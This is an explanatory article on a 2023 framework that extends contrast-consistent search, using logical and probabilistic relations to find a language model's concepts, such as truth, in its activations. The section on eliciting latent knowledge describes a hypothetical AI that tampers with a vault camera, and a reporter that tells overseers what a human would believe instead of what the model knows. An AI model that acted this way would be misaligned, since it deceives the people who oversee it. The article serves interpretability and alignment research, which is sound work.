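# Searching for a model's concepts by their shape: a generalization of contrast-consistent search

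## The problem of reading a model's beliefs, and the method the post starts from

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, passes them through a series of layers, and produces an output. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers in the middle represent. On 23 February 2023, Kaarel Hänni published "Searching for a model's concepts by their shape – a theoretical framework" on the web forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The post describes a way to look for a chosen concept among those numbers without any examples of the concept's correct values. One writes down relations that the concept has to satisfy, then searches the network for something that satisfies them. The main example is truth, where the requirement that a statement and its negation cannot both be true already narrows the search a good deal.

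Hänni wrote the post on behalf of a team. Four of its members (Hänni, Georgios Kaklamanos, Kay Kozaronek and Walter Laurito) were in John Wentworth's track of the winter 2022 cohort of SERI MATS, a training programme for AI alignment researchers. June Ku and Alex Mennen collaborated with them, and Hänni credits these two with a large fraction of the ideas. The group had set out to extend contrast-consistent search (CCS), a 2022 method. The idea of searching by shape first appeared in a rough note near the end of an earlier request for feedback by Hänni, Laurito and colleagues, *Possible ways to expand on "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision"*.

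Hänni calls the February post an interim report and acknowledges that the framework may lead to nothing in practice. Nobody had yet run the experiments the post proposes, apart from some that predate the framework, so at the time most of the evidence that such a search could work came from CCS.

### Probes and their labels

A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. In a language model, every layer produces a vector of activations for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. A probe is a small function that a researcher trains to read some property of the input from the activations. Most probes are linear, meaning that they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the products, and add a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far an input lies along that direction. Alain and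 Bengio introduced the technique in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), where they trained linear classifiers on the layers of image-recognition networks and found that the classes were easier to separate in deeper layers.

A truth probe is not hard to build from statements labeled true or false. A researcher records the activations as the model processes each one, then fits the probe's weights to predict the labels. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a probe by Bürger and colleagues, which predicts the truth of unambiguous test statements with 94% accuracy from the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B, a small open language model.

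That figure is for statements people already knew to be true or false. A probe would be most useful on questions that no human can answer, but those have no labels. A probe trained on easy questions may not work on hard ones, or even on slightly different easy ones. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts work by Levinstein and Herrmann, who showed that earlier truth probes failed on negated statements. Such a probe has probably picked up something that only correlated with truth in its training data. For other concepts, there are no easy examples to train on. Hänni's example is a model that assigns utilities to outcomes. If nobody has any idea what those utilities are, nobody can write down a single label.

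### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave the problem its best-known form. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that operates the actuators of a vault with a diamond in it. The system contains a predictor, which takes the camera feed so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out whichever plan leads to a predicted video that looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, yet lead to a predicted video that looks just as good. Christiano and colleagues argue that the model must in some sense know about the tampering to predict that video correctly. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows,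 including what its human overseers cannot check.

The natural approach is to add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Humans train it on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. But two quite different reporters can score perfectly in this training.

One is the direct translator, which reads the predictor's internal state and puts it into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the point with the diamond and checks whether it lies inside the vault. The other is the human simulator, which uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person would conclude, and gives that as its answer. As long as the human labels are correct, the two reporters agree on every training example and have identical loss.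 If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them. The two reporters give different answers when a plan would fool the person watching, which is the case the reporter was meant to handle.

Better labels restrict the problem to harder cases but don't remove it. Suppose a trusted human sabotages the vault and then labels the results, so that the labels cover tricks an onlooker would miss. A reporter that simulates a cleverer, better-informed human would still match those labels, but it would fail once the AI system exploited a fact that no human understands. Christiano and colleagues go through a series of such repairs and find a counterexample to each. Soon afterwards, ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* described the problem as unsolved in the worst case. By this standard, a training strategy fails if there is even one plausible way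 for a model to work internally that would defeat it. The argument therefore shows that human labels alone cannot rule out a human simulator, but it leaves open how often ordinary training would produce one.

### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) studies an empirical version of the same problem, using existing models and ordinary questions without labels. If no human judgement enters the training, nothing in the training rewards a probe for copying human mistakes. The paper's method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on negation coherence, which means that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Human beliefs are mostly coherent under negation too, so a probe could still end up tracking what a human would believe.

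The method starts from a list of yes-no questions and a trained language model, whose weights it leaves alone. Take the question "Are cats mammals?" and answer it both ways, which gives two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". These form a contrast pair, $x^+$ and $x^-$. One of the two is true and the other false, and the method does not need to know which. Run both through the model and record the activations at the last token, $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$. Then compute the average activation vector of all the "Yes" texts, $\mu^+$, and of all the "No" texts, $\mu^-$, and subtract each from its own group:

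$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = \phi(x^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = \phi(x^-) - \mu^-$$

The probe turns the result into a number between 0 and 1 by applying a sigmoid to a linear function, $p(x) = \sigma(\theta^T\tilde\phi(x) + b)$, where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The weights $\theta$ and the constant $b$ are all that CCS has to learn. It chooses them to make two quantities small:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[\,p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\,\right]^2$$

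$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{\,p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\,\}^2$$

The first term penalizes violations of negation coherence. Alone, it can be minimized by a useless probe that outputs 0.5 for every text. The second, the confidence term, prevents this by requiring the probe to output a value near 0 for one member of each pair. This term is also insufficient alone, because a probe that outputs 0 for every text satisfies it perfectly. CCS adds the two terms, averages over all contrast pairs, and minimizes the total by gradient descent. Burns and colleagues ran the optimization ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss.

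Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to the version ending in "No". The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, so the pair contributes 0.05. If the probe gave 0.5 to both texts, the consistency loss would be zero, but the confidence loss would be 0.25, five times the earlier total. CCS averages its two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. In the first case these are 0.9 and 0.8, so the answer is "Yes" with probability 0.85.

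The method depends on subtracting the means because, without that step, a probe could minimize the losses by detecting only the last word. Such a probe outputs 1 for every text ending in "Yes" and 0 for every text ending in "No", so both losses are exactly zero on every pair, even though it answers "Yes" to every question. It is also easy to find, since the last word is the most obvious difference between the two texts. Subtracting each group's mean is meant to remove this difference. If the final "Yes" adds roughly the same vector to the activations whatever the question, that vector is part of $\mu^+$ and the subtraction removes it, while the contribution of truth, which varies from question to question within the group, remains. Hänni thinks this roughly makes sense if features are directions in activation space and there are enough examples for the averages to settle. If the final word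 interacts with the rest of the question in a more complicated way, subtracting one average will not remove all of its effect.

A second ambiguity remains after the subtraction. If the two outputs in the example are swapped, so that the "Yes" text gets 0.2 and the "No" text 0.9, the loss is still 0.05, but the answer is now "Yes" with probability 0.15. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues sketch a way to settle this without labels. If two statements land at opposite ends, one of them is false, so their conjunction is false and should land at the "false" end. This works only if the model handles conjunctions properly, and they did not use it in their evaluations. Instead, they used labels to score each test set under both orientations and reported the better score. More than three years later, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) also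 used labels to choose the orientation when they benchmarked CCS in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, including sentiment, topic classification, story completion, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. They compared it with two other methods. Calibrated zero-shot prompting takes the model's more likely answer to a direct question, with the threshold shifted so that half of the answers fall on each side. Logistic regression is a supervised probe on the same activations, used as a ceiling. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over datasets and prompts.

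| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The means exclude T0 because it was trained on nine of the ten datasets. CCS was four points more accurate than asking the model, which closed about a quarter of the gap between asking the model and the supervised probe. T5 improved by almost 13 points, while the other four models improved by under two on average. CCS was also less sensitive to prompt wording. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot.

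Choosing the probe's orientation on the test set inflates these scores slightly, because it uses one bit of label information per test set and means that a probe can never score below 50%. The baseline also benefited from the setup, since its calibration assumes that the two answers are equally common, and Burns and colleagues had balanced the datasets so that they were. In 2022 it was surprising that unlabelled activations gave answers well above chance at all.

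The experiment with misleading prompts is more informative for ELK. Burns and colleagues put a series of absurdly wrong answers before each question (life expectancy in the United States is 10 years; telescopes work by eye beams), hoping the model would imitate them. On UnifiedQA, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is what one would expect if the probe read something other than what the model was about to output.

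This evidence is limited, though. The prefix hardly affected most of the other models, so they provided little test of whether CCS is robust to it. On UnifiedQA, the result depended on which activations the probe used. With activations from the decoder, the part of the network that produces the output, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, much as zero-shot did. A prefix with correct answers also had a similar effect on the model's behaviour. The prefix may therefore have confused the model, in which case the experiment does not show that CCS recovered answers the model internally represented as true but did not output.

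CCS probes trained on one dataset often worked on others with quite different labels; training on Amazon product reviews alone gave an average transfer accuracy of 71.8%. This counts against the idea that CCS had only learned quirks of each dataset. Burns and colleagues also tried dropping the two losses. They took the difference between the two normalized activation vectors in each pair and used the direction along which these differences varied most, which gave 70.1% accuracy, just below CCS. They read this as a sign that truth is prominent in the activations and easy to find. It also means that most of the accuracy did not depend on the losses, and that the method could have found another difference between the texts if it had been more prominent than truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues made a related objection precise by proving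 that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency structure CCS relies on.

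## How the framework turns a concept into a search

CCS searches for one concept, truth, using two conditions that its values must meet. Hänni's framework keeps the search but lets the researcher choose the concept and the conditions. The idea of defining something by the conditions it must meet comes from the philosophy of science.

### Ramsification

A new scientific theory often introduces words that nobody can yet define in older ones. Hänni borrows a toy theory with two such words: "Electrons have charge. Things with charge tickle you. Electrons cause lightning." Ramsification, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, defines both words at once. "Being an electron" and "having charge" are whichever properties make the three sentences as true as possible, so that they fail in the smallest fraction of cases. This works even though the sentences explain the two words partly through each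 other, because "tickle" and "lightning" already have meanings.

Ramsey replaced the new terms with variables, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) explains. The toy theory then becomes the claim that there are properties P and Q such that whatever has P has Q, whatever has Q tickles you, and whatever has P causes lightning. David Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) added the definitions, which Ramsey had not given. On Lewis's account, the terms name the properties that satisfy this claim, provided that exactly one set of properties does. If no set does, the terms name nothing, as with "phlogiston". They also name nothing if several sets do.

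Hänni's version allows some sentences to be false. The only earlier presentation Hänni knew of that allowed this was a talk by June Ku. But Lewis had also raised the possibility that when nothing satisfies a theory exactly, its terms name whatever comes closest, if it comes close enough.

Hänni sees two difficulties. First, it is unclear what the candidate meanings are, or even what language to state them in. Second, some contrived meaning will probably always fit. For example, all three sentences of the toy theory come out true if "having charge" means tickling you and "being an electron" means both tickling you and causing lightning, though physicists don't mean either of these things by those words.

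Hilary Putnam described a general form of this problem. If we start with any interpretation that makes a theory true, shuffle the objects in the world, and adjust every property to match, the theory's sentences all stay true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such arguments as a severe problem for Lewis's account unless something restricts the candidates. In 1984, Lewis responded by allowing only properties that correspond to natural kinds.

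The post's remedy has the same form. A trained network has learned representations that are useful for its task, so Hänni proposes searching only among those. This gives a concrete set of candidates and some reason to think that many of them are sensible abstractions. It also changes the target of the search from the concept itself to the model's representation of it, which is what someone asking about a model's beliefs wants anyway. But "natural" now means useful to the network, so the candidates include some unwanted ones, such as whether a text ends in "Yes", which is useful for a language model to track.

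### Features, prefeatures and concepts

Let $X$ be the set of inputs a model can take, such as texts or images. A function $g: X \to A$ takes each input to the activations it produces. A feature is a function of the input that one can read off those activations in a simple way:

$$f = h \circ g, \qquad h: A \to Y_f$$

Here $h$ is the simple readout and $Y_f$ is the set of values the feature can take. In Hänni's examples, which come from an image model, one feature might be 1 if the picture contains a snout and 0 otherwise, another might give the horizontal position of the main object, and a third might give the direction of gravity as a point on a sphere. The readout has to be simple because a complicated one could compute things from the activations that the model itself had never computed.

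Hänni admits that this definition is incomplete, because a feature should also be one of the units the model computes with. Nobody has a procedure that lists those units, so a practical search runs over prefeatures, a smooth family of candidates that will nearly always include some the model does not use. For CCS, the family is all linear probes with a sigmoid on the activations at one position in one layer, and each setting of the weights and the constant gives a prefeature. Small changes to these settings make small changes to the output, so gradient descent can search the family.

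A concept is also a function of the input, $c: X \to Y_c$. Truth maps a sentence to a value between 0 and 1. Hänni's other examples include how easy terrain is to cross and whether another agent is an adversary. Nobody has to know the values of $c$ in advance. Hänni is unsure that such a function captures everything about a concept. For example, the concept of a planet depends partly on its connection with stars and gravity, but the function records only which inputs the concept applies to.

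An assignment $e$ picks a feature $f_c = e(c)$ for each concept, with values of the right type. A loss $L$ takes the values of the chosen features on all the inputs and returns a number, which its designer must make exceptionally low for the concepts' true values. The search looks for the assignment with the lowest loss. Hänni calls this a bet that the resulting features are the model's versions of the concepts. The bet can fail because the loss may be just as low for other values, and most of the work in designing $L$ goes into preventing that.

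### Writing the loss

Hänni's recipe begins with a list of relations that the concept satisfies. Most of the relations that come to mind are equations between the concept's values on a few related inputs, together called a contrast tuple. Hänni rewrites each equation as $r = 0$, substitutes the feature's values into $r$, and sums the squared results over all the tuples.

For CCS the tuples are pairs. The post gives three: "2+2 is 4" with "2+2 is not 4", "Dolphins are birds" with "Dolphins are not birds", and "Utilitarianism is incorrect" with "Utilitarianism is correct". Nobody has to settle the last one to use it. Negation coherence becomes

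$$r = 1 - f(Q) - f(\neg Q)$$

where $\neg Q$ is the negation of $Q$. Squaring $r$ gives the CCS consistency loss. The confidence term comes from a second relation on the same pairs, $\min\{f(Q), f(\neg Q)\} = 0$.

With CCS in this form, other relations could serve the same purpose. Hänni would find it more natural to replace negation coherence with $\max\{f(Q), f(\neg Q)\} = 1$. If the smaller value is 0 and the larger is 1, they add up to 1, so negation coherence needs no separate condition. Another option is to keep negation coherence and require $f(Q)(1 - f(Q)) = 0$ for every sentence, which holds only when $f(Q)$ is 0 or 1. Hänni had not tried either option.

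Some conditions don't take the form of an equation on a tuple. To express that a concept is far from constant, one can add the negative of the feature's variance over a sample of inputs, so that a feature that varies more has a lower loss. The full loss is a weighted sum over all the relations $p$:

$$L = \sum_p \lambda_p L_p$$

The weights $\lambda_p$ set how much each relation counts, and the researcher has to choose them.

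Next, the researcher asks whether anything else at least as natural as the intended concept would also score well. If so, they add a relation that the concept satisfies and the rival violates. Any rival they don't think of stays in the search. A search over prefeatures may also need a penalty on complicated probes, such as the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Unlike the relations, this penalty depends on the probe's parameters, not its outputs. Hänni says that designing $L$ takes cleverness that the formalism doesn't supply.

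### Labels as relations

Ordinary supervised probing fits the same form. Each label is a relation on a single input, $r = f(x) - y$, where $y$ is the label of input $x$. Summing $r^2$ over all the labels gives the usual least-squares loss. A probe trained on 10,000 labels uses 10,000 relations, while CCS uses two. Hänni treats the number of relations as a scale that runs from unsupervised to supervised probing.

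This count is also meant to indicate how natural a concept is for the model. If a couple of relations can single out a concept among everything the activations could encode, the concept has a short description in terms of the model's own representations, and Hänni infers that it must be very natural for the model. A concept that a probe can recover only from thousands of labels is natural in a much weaker sense.

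The inference seems broadly right, but the number of relations is a rough measure. Negation coherence is one relation, but CCS applies it to a whole dataset of pairs, and whoever builds the pairs has to know which sentences contradict each other. CCS also needed its normalization step before the two relations would work. And a short list of relations is evidence of naturalness only if the search found the intended concept, which someone usually has to check with labels.

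For some concepts it is hard to write down relations directly. Hänni's example is the dependency tree of a sentence, which links each word to the word it depends on. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* describes a way to find such trees in the language model BERT. The probe is a linear map $B$ that takes the activation vector $h_i$ of each word to a point in a smaller space. Training adjusts $B$ until the squared distance between any two points matches the number of links between the two words in the tree:

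$$d_T(i,j) = \lVert Bh_i - Bh_j \rVert^2$$

In "The dog barked", "the" depends on "dog" and "dog" depends on "barked", so the three squared distances should be 1, 1 and 2. The recovered tree is the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance. Here, that set includes the two links of length 1 and leaves out the one between "the" and "barked".

The relation constrains the points $Bh_i$, and the tree is a function of them. Hänni therefore suggests treating the points as the concepts to search for, and calls the search semi-supervised because training supplies the distances but not the points. The general advice is to search for quantities that satisfy simple relations and compute the harder concept from them.

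### Too many relations or too few

Each added relation rules out some other candidates, but it also assumes something about how the model works internally. Hänni warns that a search with too many relations may describe something that does not exist inside the model. Using too few makes the search unlikely to find the intended concept. The search can work only if that concept is roughly the most natural thing that satisfies the relations.

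Lewis described the same trade-off for scientific theories in 1970. The stronger a theory is, the less likely it is that several sets of things satisfy it, and the more likely it is that nothing does. In either case, Lewis could say that the theory's terms name nothing, but gradient descent always returns a probe. If the model lacks the concept, the search returns the nearest match, and a high loss may be the only sign of this. If several features fit, the search returns one of them, and which one can depend on the random initialization.

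On some datasets, the accuracy of a CCS probe depends on its random starting point. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS probes from 30 random starting points on each of nine datasets, using layer 16 of the language model Llama-2-7b. On statements about which country a city is in, every probe reached 99% accuracy. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%.

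### CCS without gradient descent

Schouten and Bloem removed one CCS term at a time on the five datasets where the method worked well. With only the confidence term, mean accuracy was still between 81% and 100%. With only the consistency term, it fell to between 60% and 70%. The confidence term therefore seems to do more than stop the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input. When they used only the consistency term and prevented that solution by fixing the length of the weight vector and removing directions in which the training activations do not vary, accuracy hardly recovered.

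In their explanation, a probe can easily be consistent along a direction in which the activations barely vary. Every output is then close to 0.5, so the two outputs for any pair add up to about 1, whatever the direction represents. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions with a lot of variation, where consistency is more informative, but it does so crudely, because it favours these directions even when the concept lies elsewhere. Schouten and Bloem argue for searching for relative consistency, meaning that the sum of the two members of a pair should be small compared with the members themselves.

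This version has an exact solution. Take a direction $n$ of length 1, and let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the positions along it of the two members of pair $i$, after the usual subtraction of means. Square the sum of the two positions, subtract the squares of the separate positions, and add up the results over all pairs:

$$\sum_i \left[(a_i + b_i)^2 - a_i^2 - b_i^2\right] = 2\sum_i a_i b_i$$

The total is strongly negative when the members of each pair lie far out on opposite sides. It is a quadratic function of $n$, so standard linear algebra can minimize it as an eigenvalue problem, without a random starting point. This gives a full set of perpendicular directions (eigenvectors), each with a number (its eigenvalue) that measures how strongly the members of the pairs oppose each other along it. A second version uses the ratio of the two quantities instead of their difference. As with CCS, neither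 version determines which end of a direction means "true".

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the datasets, with the activations taken at the answer token.

| Dataset | CCS, lowest | CCS, median | CCS, highest | Difference version | Ratio version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| IMDB film reviews | 86 | 87 | 88 | 87 | 87 |
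| SNLI (entailment) | 49 | 86 | 90 | 82 | 73 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 51 | 55 | 68 | 53 | 52 |
| RTE (entailment) | 46 | 50 | 61 | 50 | 50 |

The new methods match CCS where it is stable and otherwise score between its best and worst runs, so they improve reproducibility but not accuracy. They do improve on the simpler method from the 2022 paper, which takes the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the final full stop, that method scored 51% to 56% on three datasets where the difference version scored 93% to 99%.

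The eigenvalues also help to diagnose a failed search. On the Amazon reviews, one eigenvalue stands well above the rest, which suggests that the pairs differ in one main respect. On COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, two stand out. The direction with the largest eigenvalue tracked whether an answer describes something pleasant. After "A man cut in front of me in the long line", for example, it separated "I confronted him" from "I smiled at him". The direction with the next largest eigenvalue predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs. So the model represented something close to truth on COPA, but another feature fitted the relations better. The eigenvalues showed that there were two candidates, but identifying them required examples and labels.

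Schouten and Bloem also searched over groups of four statements instead of pairs. For each city, the statements named the right or the wrong country, with or without "not". The search found three perpendicular directions. One separated true statements from false ones, another separated statements by whether they would be true without "not", and the third separated them by whether "not" was present. This is a small example of the post's proposal to use larger tuples and look for several concepts at once. The exact solution depends on negation coherence being linear, so relations that involve a minimum or a product would still need gradient descent.

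### Whether anyone can list a model's features

For part of the post, Hänni supposes that "Anthropic et al." have found a way to list all of a model's features. The search would then only have to match concepts to features on that list. The usual tool for making such a list is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large dictionary.

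These dictionaries fit some concepts badly. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that ages, temperatures, days and colours lie along curved shapes in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Sparse autoencoders tend to break such a shape into fragments, and they can do this in many ways, so two training runs can give different and equally valid lists of features. In an example from Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, one curve arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", while the autoencoder's features for it have labels such as 'Words beginning with "Hor"'.

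A newer method looks for small subspaces instead of single directions. Fel, Kowal and Byun applied it to the image model DINOv3 in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* and found that most concepts take up two to four dimensions. Hänni's definitions allow for such concepts, since a feature can take values in any space, but the prefeatures that CCS searches do not allow for them. One direction may be enough for a two-valued concept such as truth, but it would capture only part of a cycle such as the days of the week.

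Other researchers think the network's individual neurons may already be the list. Cammarata proposes this as a working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, and Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. A search could therefore loop over neurons. But Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Some of a model's knowledge may therefore be stored in combinations of neurons, and there are far too many combinations to check one by one.

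Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its main effort over the past year from breaking models down into components to research that could help safety work within 18 months. Nearly four years after the post, anyone running its search still has to search over prefeatures.

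## The concepts the post proposes to look for

Truth satisfies many laws besides negation coherence, and the search could use each of them as another relation. Hänni starts with truth, adding the rest of logic and then the laws of probability, before moving on to other concepts, such as an agent's preferences and the energy of a physical system.

### Truth under all the rules of logic

Suppose a probe labels every sentence of a formal language 0 or 1. Hänni counts the labels as coherent if there is a possible world where the axioms hold and the true sentences are exactly those labeled 1. Nobody can inspect whole worlds, but the definition is equivalent to three conditions on small groups of sentences. Exactly one of a sentence and its negation gets 1, every axiom gets 1, and the conclusion of an inference rule gets 1 whenever all its premises do. Each condition is a relation on a contrast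 tuple, and a researcher can check it on as many tuples as they like.

The post's version of propositional logic has a single inference rule, modus ponens, which derives Q from P and "if P then Q" (written P → Q). With labels of 0 and 1, the rule fails only if both premises get 1 and Q gets 0. But probes output values in between, and Hänni sees several ways to extend the rule to them and no principled way to choose. The post settles on the idea that at least one of P, P → Q and "not Q" must be false. If $t$ is the probe's output, this becomes

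$$\min\{\,t(P),\; t(P\to Q),\; 1-t(Q)\,\} = 0$$

Say the probe gives 0.9 to "it rained last night", 0.8 to "if it rained last night, the street is wet" and 0.3 to "the street is wet". The three numbers in the equation are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the violation is 0.7, and squaring it adds 0.49 to the loss.

This equation leaves no room for uncertainty. Let P and Q be the statements that two separate fair coins land heads. Sensible values are 0.5 for each and 0.75 for P → Q, which logic treats as "not P, or Q". Yet the minimum is then 0.5, a large violation. The equation holds only if one of the three numbers in the minimum is 0, so it pushes the probe towards extreme answers, much as the confidence term does.

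The choice of extension can matter. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data for Entity-Relation Extraction through Probabilistic Constraint Satisfaction* (2021) compared several ways of turning logical constraints into a loss on a different task, extracting entities and relations from text. With three labelled examples per class, a method that replaces "and" with multiplication improved on the baseline by 5.3%, and a method that computes the constraint exactly improved on it by 8.0%.

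The extra relations rule out many labelings. For example, there are 16 ways to label the four sentences P, Q, "P and Q" and "P or Q" with 0 and 1. Only four are coherent, because the labels of P and Q determine the labels of the other two sentences.

| P | Q | P and Q | P or Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four combinations of truth values for P and Q are still allowed, though. Logic constrains how a compound sentence relates to its parts, but not the values of the parts themselves, so 100 unrelated statements still have $2^{100}$ coherent labellings. To narrow these down further, the method relies on the requirement that one simple probe produce all the values. For example, a probe that detects pleasant content would probably give "P and Q" a value between those of a pleasant P and an unpleasant Q, whereas a probe for truth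 must give it the lower of the two values.

Statements constrain each other more when they are about the same subject. Hänni suggests starting with a selected set, such as combinations of statements that each give a range for a famous building's height. If a tower is between 100 and 200 metres tall or between 200 and 300, then it is between 100 and 300, and a probe's outputs have to be consistent with that whatever the tower's height is.

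The table also shows how conjunctions can settle which end of the direction means "true", as Burns and colleagues suggested. Swapping every 0 and 1 in its second row makes P 0 and Q 1, but it also makes "P and Q" 1 and "P or Q" 0, which is incoherent. The swap is detectable only when P and Q have different labels and the model distinguishes "and" from "or". If the two words exchanged meanings, the swapped labels would be coherent.

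Conditionals are harder to use than conjunctions. Hänni points out that English barely separates "supposing P, Q" from "P and Q" and "P implies Q". In the post's example, someone supposes that the present King of France is bald and concludes that he has no hair. It is unclear which of the three readings a language model would represent.

### Probabilities instead of truth values

Hänni's other proposal is to treat the probe's outputs as probabilities. The confidence term penalizes a probe for assigning 0.5 to "My next coin toss will land heads", even though 0.5 is the right value. As *Probability Distributions Over Possible Worlds* (2013) explains, two basic sentences give four possible worlds, and the probability of any sentence built from them is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true. A set of values is coherent if some distribution over worlds produces it.

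Hänni takes the conditions for this from a theorem by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, whose paper the research institute MIRI released as a draft in 2013. Every tautology must have probability 1, every contradiction must have probability 0, and for any two sentences

$$t(P) = t(P \wedge Q) + t(P \wedge \neg Q)$$

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Logically equivalent sentences must also get equal values, so a search would need relations that equate "P and Q" with "Q and P".

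In an earlier request for feedback, the team proposed a simpler rule. For any P and Q, exactly one of "P and Q", "P and not Q", "not P and Q" and "not P and not Q" is true, so their probabilities must add up to 1. Hänni and colleagues also suggested questions with more than two answers, such as the value of a remote digit of a number, where the probabilities of the ten possible digits must add up to 1.

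Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, give a general way to turn such conditions into a loss. They measure how far the probe's values are from the nearest coherent set. For a statement and its negation, if the measure is twice the squared difference, the result is exactly the consistency loss of CCS. For P, Q and "P and Q", the coherent values are those for which $t(P \wedge Q)$ is at least 0, is no larger than $t(P)$ or $t(Q)$, and satisfies

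$$t(P) + t(Q) - t(P \wedge Q) \le 1$$

If a probe gives 0.7 to "tomorrow will be warm", 0.6 to "tomorrow will be rainy" and 0.1 to "tomorrow will be warm and rainy", the left side is 1.2. The nearest coherent values are about 0.63, 0.53 and 0.17, and the loss is about 0.027. The two coins that violated the modus ponens equation would have no loss here.

Hänni and colleagues hoped that relations of this kind could replace the confidence term. These relations exclude a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything, since four values of 0.5 add up to 2 instead of 1. But they allow another useless probe, which outputs 0.5 for any single statement or its negation and 0.25 for any two joined by "and". Its outputs for the four combinations add up to 1, and 0.5 equals 0.25 plus 0.25, so every relation holds. These outputs are the right probabilities for someone who regards all the statements as independent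 tosses of a fair coin. They form a valid probability distribution, so no further law of probability can exclude this probe.

A linear probe could find this solution easily, because it only needs a direction that detects "and", with a value of 0 before the sigmoid for single statements and about −1.1 for conjunctions. Subtracting a separate mean for each sentence form, as CCS does for "Yes" and "No", would prevent the probe from using the form, but it would also remove a real difference, because conjunctions are true less often than their parts. The search therefore needs something from outside probability theory, such as a few known answers or a reward for variation among sentences of the same form.

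Hess and Levine consider several replacements for the confidence term, including a penalty on the entropy, or overall uncertainty, of the distribution. They also suggest that some measures of incoherence might need no extra term, because the sigmoid is steepest near 0.5. Noise in the activations disturbs the probe's values most there, so extreme values would have a lower expected loss. Their calculation holds the noise fixed, but a probe can reduce its noise by shrinking its weights.

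Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, commented on the request for feedback. He initially doubted that conjunctions and disjunctions could prevent useless solutions without the confidence term, then edited the comment to say the idea had a reasonable chance of working. The probe that reads only sentence form supports his initial doubt. His larger worry was that the open models of the time might handle conjunctions so badly that a linear probe could not classify them accurately, though he still wanted someone to try.

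### Experiments with "and", "or" and "not"

Later in 2023, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used the logic of conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*. This removed the need for the labels that Burns and colleagues had used to decide which end means "true".

*CCS on compound sentences* tests the worry about conjunctions on larger models. It starts from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Each item gives the model one answer to a question, or two joined by "and" or "or", and ends with "True" or "False". The table gives the percentage of items each probe classified correctly using activations from a middle layer.

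| Probe | Llama 2 70B: single | "and" | "or" | Llama 3 70B: single | "and" | "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
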